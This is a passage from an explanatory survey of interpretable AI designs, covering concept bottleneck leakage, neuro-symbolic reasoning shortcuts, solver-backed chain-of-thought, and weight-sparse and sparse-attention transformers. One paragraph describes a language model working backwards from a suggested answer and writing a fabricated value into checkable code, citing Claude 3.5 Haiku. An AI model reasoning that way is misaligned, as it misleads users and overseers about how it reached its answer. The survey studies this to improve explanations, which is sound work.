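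| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

For the ordinary network, the last two columns show how well probes could read the concepts from its activations. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it made the bird models less accurate. However, it reduced errors when the background was misleading. In one experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different type in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

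To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But for one joint model, trained with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Its f apparently relied on information in the scores that the true concepts didn't contain.

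### Scores that contain more than the concept

Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with a model that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Correct yes-or-no answers would settle the question only for those two digits. The other eight are half odd and half even, so the model would have to guess, and its accuracy would be at most 60% if all digits were equally common. Yet models that pass on scores instead of yes-or-no answers can reach high accuracy.

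They can do this because a score also reflects what else the digit looks like. Suppose a 9 gets a score of 0.25 for "this is a 4", because nines resemble fours, while a 6 gets 0.05. Both scores mean "probably not a 4", but f can learn that 0.25 indicates a 9. The explanation would then be that the model answered "odd" because the digit was somewhat likely to be a 4, although 4 is even. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that, in general, a score with leakage can't be read as the probability that the concept is present.

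*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores, ĉ, give about the output once the yes-or-no concepts, c, are known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c)

Suppose 100 patients all have bone spurs, and half of them have severe arthritis. Knowing that a patient has a spur doesn't help distinguish severe cases from mild ones. If the model scores spurs at 0.9 for every severe case and 0.7 for every mild one, the severity can be determined from the score alone, so the leakage is 1 bit per patient. A radiologist who corrected all these scores to 1 would erase that information and make the grades worse, as happened with the joint model.

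*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this task leakage, where a score carries more information about the output than the concept does, from leakage between concepts. For example, a score for wing colour might also carry information about the beak, so an explanation that cited the wing would be partly about the beak.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true ones don't. In the odd-or-even task, any accuracy clearly above 60% would suggest leakage. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, since a model can be right about every spur and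 still encode severity in the exact score.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods, including saliency maps, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Saliency maps are unreliable, so the failed corrections are better evidence that f uses more than the named concepts.

### Closing the leak

The obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no before f receives it, so that 0.25 and 0.05 both become "no". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains why rounding or something like it is needed. Ordinary training makes the scores sufficient (they contain the information about the concept) but does not ensure that they are minimal (they contain only that information).

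Independent training counters leakage in another way. It trains f without g's scores, so f can't learn to use any extra information in them. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts helped independent models more than the other two kinds. On birds, the independent model was about four percentage points less accurate than the joint model.

Leakage may explain part of that gap. In the joint bird model, f received raw scores that could take any value. When Koh and colleagues converted these scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the conversion made the model harder to train. The probabilities may also have carried less extra information than the raw scores.

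Some designers give each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. This improves accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something important, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that it tends to increase leakage. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on, instead represent explicitly how concepts vary together, so f doesn't need to pick up these correlations from hidden differences in the scores.

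### Networks that recognise and programs that reason

In a concept bottleneck model, f is usually still a trained network, though often a small one. Neuro-symbolic systems replace it with rules or a program. Koh and colleagues mention that their models are related to a system Yi and colleagues built in 2018 to answer questions about pictures.

Suppose a picture shows a red cube with a blue ball and a green ball to its right, and someone asks how many balls are to the right of the red cube. One network lists the objects with their colours, shapes and positions. Another translates the question into a short program, which ordinary software then runs:

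1. Find the red cube.
2. Find everything to its right.
3. Keep the balls.
4. Count them.

The answer is 2, and the explanation is the program with its intermediate results. If the user wants to know why it isn't 3, she can see which objects each step kept.

A plain concept bottleneck with one "ball" unit for the whole picture doesn't represent which object is the ball. Relational concept models score concepts for each object and relations for each ordered pair of objects, so an explanation can cite a specific object, such as a blue ball. With three objects, there are six scores for "is to the right of". The same rule applies to every pair, so a new object doesn't need a new rule.

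Networks are often uncertain about what they recognise, so many systems calculate with probabilities. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a common design adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that lead to a given answer under the rules, K:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over every c that gives y under K

One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, independently of each other. The probability of a red light alone is 0.72, of a pedestrian alone 0.02 and of both 0.18, so the car stops with a probability of 0.92. A designer can guarantee that the car stops whenever it recognises a pedestrian, but not that it recognises every pedestrian.

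### Language models that write the program

Language models can write such programs for a much wider range of questions. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) wanted to rule out answers that don't follow from the written reasoning. In one case they cite, a model working on a problem about selling toys reached sums of $195 and $200, then answered 0, which appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

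In their method, a language model translates the question into code with comments, and a separate program, the solver, runs it. In one problem, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. The model wrote code that sets Rob's time to 2 × 60 minutes and Royce's to twice that plus 40, and the solver returned 280. With ordinary written reasoning, the same model left Rob's time in hours, wrote that 2 × 2 + 40 equals 80 + 40, and answered 120.

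The table gives the share of correct answers for Codex, an OpenAI model that the company withdrew in 2023.

| Task | Ordinary written reasoning | Code run by a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Questions that need background facts (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Much of the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems depended on the solver. Accuracy fell by about 51 percentage points when the model wrote the same kind of code but predicted the result itself.

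The code faithfully explains how the solver reached the answer. Lyu and colleagues state that the translation stage remains opaque, so the code doesn't explain why the model wrote those lines. For example, to find out whether an apple sinks in water, the model wrote that an apple has a density of about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre, and the solver compared this with water's density of 1. The code shows this comparison but not how the language model's weights produced the 0.75.

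This gap lets a model work backwards from a suggested answer, as Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing with a cosine. A model that had seen a suggested answer of 4 could write 0.8 into its program as the cosine, and the solver would correctly multiply it by 5. The user could check every step and still not learn that the model had chosen 0.8 to reach 4.

The comments beside the code are weaker evidence than the code because the solver ignores them. Nothing forces them to agree with the lines they describe either, which is the objection Swartout raised to canned text in expert systems. Leaving the comments out made little difference to accuracy on three of the four tasks where Lyu and colleagues tried it, but on the fourth, family relationships, it made the model much worse at writing the code.

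A correct answer doesn't prove that the program is sensible, either. When Lyu and colleagues asked people to check the reasoning behind correct answers, the reviewers judged more than 90% of it fully correct for mathematics but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no guess is often right. One explanation was faithful but wrong. The model correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

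*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition is about correctness rather than faithfulness. If the model mistranslates "some" as "all", the solver's steps still show how it reached its answer, but the answer is to a different question from the user's. *SymbolLKG* (2026) feeds error messages back to the language model until the code runs, and describes the result as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment. But a mistranslation can run without producing an error message, and the resulting proof is then of the wrong statement.

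### Right answers from wrong concepts

Rounding the scores and running a fixed program would prevent most hidden signalling, but the concepts can still be wrong. Labelling concepts is expensive, so designers of neuro-symbolic systems often supply only the correct answers and let the network learn concepts that lead to them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

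Suppose the rule is "answer yes if exactly one of c1 and c2 is true", and a network has learned to label each concept true when it is false and false when it is true.

| True c1 and c2 | What the network reports | Answer from the true concepts | Answer from the reported concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | true, true | no | no |
| false, true | true, false | yes | yes |
| true, false | false, true | yes | yes |
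| true, true | false, false | no | no |

The network gets every answer right using entirely wrong concepts. More training data wouldn't help, since the table already covers all possible cases. Marconato and colleagues show more generally that when different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a sufficiently flexible network can fit even unlimited data with the wrong concepts.

The rule for the car has the same weakness, because pedestrians and red lights both mean "stop". A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still makes the right decision every time in training. But when the car stops for someone crossing at a green light, the system's explanation would be that the light was red. If engineers then added a rule letting ambulances pass red lights in an emergency, an ambulance using this network would drive on towards the pedestrian.

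Swapping internal values, the test that Geiger and colleagues use for causal explanations, wouldn't reveal that the "red light" unit is misnamed. If an experimenter switches that unit on, the car stops, and if she switches both units off, it goes, as the program specifies. The explanation is therefore faithful to the steps from the concepts to the decision. Changing the picture does reveal the wrong name, because removing the pedestrian switches off the "red light" unit even though no light has changed.

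A formal proof can fail for the same reason. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" unit is on, but the proof doesn't cover people on the road if that unit responds to something else. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists debugging and corrections by users among the other tasks this problem harms.

Shortcuts also occur in trained networks. In a standard test, a network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. If the training data contain just 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, the network can read the 3 as a 1, the 2 as a 4, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6, and still get both sums right. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) trained networks on digit sums and found shortcuts in what they had learned. One network had learned a shortcut even though it had also learned to redraw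 the digits from its concepts. This is possible because a code that consistently confuses digits can still contain everything needed to redraw them.

### Fixing what a concept means

Whether a shortcut is possible depends partly on the rule. If the network learns the sum of c1 and c2 instead of whether exactly one is true, two trues give 2 and two falses give 0, so swapping true and false for both concepts no longer works. The same applies to adding digits. Suppose one network classifies both pictures, gives every picture of the same digit the same label, and trains on pairs of identical digits as well as mixed pairs. Two sevens add up to 14, and 7 is the only digit that gives 14 when added to itself, so the network must label a seven as 7 to get that sum right.

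Marconato and colleagues review a proof by Wang and colleagues that, under conditions of this kind, a network that learns the sums must also learn the digits. With two digits, the bound on misread digits shrinks with the square root of the error rate on sums, so making wrong sums 100 times rarer lowers the bound only by a factor of 10.

Few practical rules are this informative. Suppose a car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight combinations of these three concepts, one means "go" and seven mean "stop", so the label "stop" gives the network very little information about what was in front of the car. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules and offers a check for one kind. If swapping two concept values turns one acceptable reading into another, the rules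 can't exclude shortcuts. Rules that pass this check may still allow shortcuts.

A few labelled examples can help a network tell apart concepts that the rule alone can't distinguish. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) considers two pictured digits that add up to 10, which could be any of nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. One labelled picture of each of the ten digits shows the network what they look like, which favours the right pair. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also uses labelled examples as prototypes. The method depends on new pictures resembling the labelled ones, which is easier to ensure for digits than for everything a car may meet on a road.

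Engineers can also make a system show its uncertainty. Suppose they train several networks on the "exactly one" rule, and half of them learn the concepts backwards. All the networks agree on every answer, but their average score for each concept is 0.5, so the user knows not to trust an explanation that cites that concept. This method fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues think that finding effective remedies that don't need a lot of labelling is an open problem.

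Labelling is a larger obstacle in a language model. Engineers can place a layer of named concepts just before the model chooses its next word, so that a user can see that "medicine" raised the probability of "dose" and switch that concept off. But nobody can list every concept needed to write ordinary text. If the list is incomplete, the model either writes worse or needs a side channel that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that such a side channel prevents users from cleanly changing one concept, because it may carry the same concept implicitly. Switching off "medicine" might then leave "dose" almost as likely as before, and the user would have to find out what the unnamed part of the network was doing.

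## Can a language model be built with sparse, readable connections?

The unnamed part of a language model is hard to follow partly because almost every unit is connected to many others. Engineers can remove most of these connections without deciding in advance what any unit should stand for. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They expected that having few connections would make it hard for a unit to spread one concept over many others.

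### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers that predict the next token (a word, symbol or piece of a word) in Python programs. After each adjustment of the weights, the training program keeps a limited number of the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring minus signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix holds 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the limit is two, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The limit starts at the full number of weights and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

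Sparse autoencoders are also used to find sparsity, but in the activations of an already trained model. The online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse interactions between parts.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the sparsity limit) that predicted Python equally well.

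### How one model closes a quotation mark

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark but must close with the same kind. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Its layers pass information through channels, which are positions in a shared list of numbers that every layer can read and add to.

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer writes to two channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark and works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
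2. Much later, an attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most where they match best. The query is constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies a value from the tokens it attends to. This value comes from the second channel, so the end of the string receives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
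4. The number makes the matching mark more likely as the next token.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the match is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The head then gives the opening mark e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of its attention. If the second channel is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the end of the string receives 0.88 or −0.88.

Nobody designed the quote detector. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without choosing the task first.

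### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among ten tokens and a flat list of the same length has one. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the circuit is likely to close it with one bracket instead of two.

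Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. This explanation is good by the prediction standard of Mayne and colleagues, because it predicted answers to inputs that were not used to find it. The alternative explanation that the model counts opening brackets sounds just as plausible but would have predicted the wrong answers.

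A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns the value, and a later head uses that name to retrieve the type. This is a form of binding, and the circuit includes the attention steps that the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave unexplained. However, the traced version of the task always uses the same variable name, and the researchers describe the circuit as only partly interpretable.

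### Does the pruned circuit match the model?

The pruning results show that the circuits are sufficient for their tasks. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary by removing only them, and performance became much worse. But they acknowledge that freezing a part at its average is a fairly weak test of whether it matters. In early experiments, circuits performed much worse when the frozen parts took values from other texts. The researchers also rescaled the pruned models' outputs, and were unsure whether this was justified.

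In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. Drori also found that pruning can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Given a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, the pruning program found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts.

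Pruning also changed the roles of some parts. One unit responded to women's names in the pruned model and to men's names in the original, so a label based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original. In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The pruning examples always combined a man and a woman, so a circuit could find the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. With two names of the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, which means they had chosen the opposite of the second name's gender.

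Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. The experiments also set removed parts to zero instead of their average values, which usually made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The bracket explanation is better supported than the 16-fold reduction because its predictions held in the unpruned model. Nobody yet knows how much of the reduction would remain if the pruning method rewarded faithfulness as well as small size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies a related problem in dense and weight-sparse models, treating the level of sparsity as one influence on what researchers conclude about circuits.

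### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured

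recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored there − original error) / (error without the weight − original error)

Suppose the error is 2.000 originally, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.001 when the weight works only where the rule applies. Restoring the weight only in those places undoes 90% of the increase in error. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply should undo very little. A rule passes if the first percentage is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

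| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary small model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. They varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. In the first model, one weight mattered only at the words "import" and "from". A unit that responded to numbers had nine incoming weights, some of which mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit ones.

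This is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, though most nonzero weights still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on much earlier text.

### The cost of sparse weights

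Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, simplifies its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant both simplifies the circuits and improves prediction, because there are more possible positions for those weights. But Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

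Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fill those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for multiplying blocks performs about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Training also has to calculate adjustments for the zero weights, since any of them might become nonzero again.

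Gao and colleagues therefore think that the method can't produce or fully explain a leading model, although they hope to match GPT-3's ability. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. One channel in the sparse model represents the type of quotation mark. When they changed it from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The readable channel therefore corresponds to something the dense model uses, but the models' other steps could still differ.

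### Adding sparse attention after training

Engineers can make only part of a model sparse, which is much cheaper. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with finished models. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight. They added a gate to each link between two tokens, which opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. Further training then solves

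minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction error ≤ τ

where τ is a limit close to the original model's error. While the error is below τ, the program increases the pressure to close gates, and when the error exceeds τ, it reduces the pressure.

For GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, τ was 3.50, compared with an original error of 3.48, and the trained model used 0.22% of its attention links. For OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, τ was 2.29, compared with an original error of 2.25, and the trained model used 0.44% of its links. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a set of standard tests. Attention can therefore become very sparse with little loss of accuracy, in models far larger than the weight-sparse ones.

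The circuits also became smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the text, Draye and colleagues found that nine attention heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention links. The researchers chose the parts by ranking their individual effects instead of searching for any combination that worked, which probably leaves less room for the accidental circuits that Drori found.

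Sparse attention also simplifies attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The researchers could then trace why these few heads attended to the word "large", and found that features for "opposite" and "large" were responsible. But sparse attention limits only where information travels. The MLP layers keep their dense weights, so the information can still be spread across many units. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

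### Making units compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to make the units of the MLP layers readable. Their design multiplies each unit's input by its share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that occupies one unit keeps its strength, while one spread evenly over four units, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength in each. This should make training more likely to give each concept its own unit.

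With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. This performance gap disappeared when Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation step, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their spread. They came to suspect that this step allows superposition to return. For example, if a concept has the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the softmax unit reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation restores the original. A researcher who inspects the units before normalisation sees only weak activity, although later layers receive the pattern at full strength.

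In a blind comparison, evaluators spent a minute or two on each unit, looking for one concept that explained most of its strongest activations. They succeeded for about 60% of the softmax-gated units and 35% of the ordinary ones in models of up to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 50 billion weights, the figures were 42% and 33%. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a unit can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Any mixing of concepts hidden by the softmax gating would be in these weak activations.

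*Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, uses a stricter limit that keeps a fixed number of units in an MLP layer active and sets the others to zero. This leaves no weak activations for normalisation to enlarge, though a concept could still be a combination of active units. The main model scored 0.866 on an automated test of how interpretable its units are, and moderate increases in width could compensate for extreme sparsity. The paper presents the model mainly as a testbed for interpretability methods. Ordinary models may also need less untangling than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP units as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

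### Curves instead of weights

Barez and colleagues include Kolmogorov–Arnold networks among the designs intended to be interpretable from the start. These networks take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables, each within a limited range, can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

Each connection applies its own learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and the units only add their inputs. For example, a network can compute x × y as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. One unit adds x and y, another adds x and −y, and their outgoing connections apply the curves s²/4 and −s²/4, where s is the unit's sum. A person who plots these curves and recognises the squares can recover the formula.

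This suits problems with a few meaningful inputs, such as finding a law of physics from measurements. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves will be simple enough to recognise. In a language model, most curves would also take unnamed activations as input, and there would be far too many curves to plot.

### Naming the parts

People have to name the parts of a weight-sparse model after training, unlike the parts of Diederich's networks. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, including time to remove unnecessary parts by hand and test their descriptions with interventions. They found that only some parts of the circuits had a single meaning across all the training text, so a label that is right for one task may be wrong elsewhere.

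The model also has no component that answers a user's questions. For quotation marks, a programmer could now write one that reads the two channels and the attention head while the model runs and reports, "The model wrote a double mark because the string opened with one." Like MYCIN's answers, this sentence would be based on the computation itself. But a user is more likely to ask why the model used a particular design for a whole program. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large. They also think such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A component could then report every step accurately without giving the user an answer she could understand.
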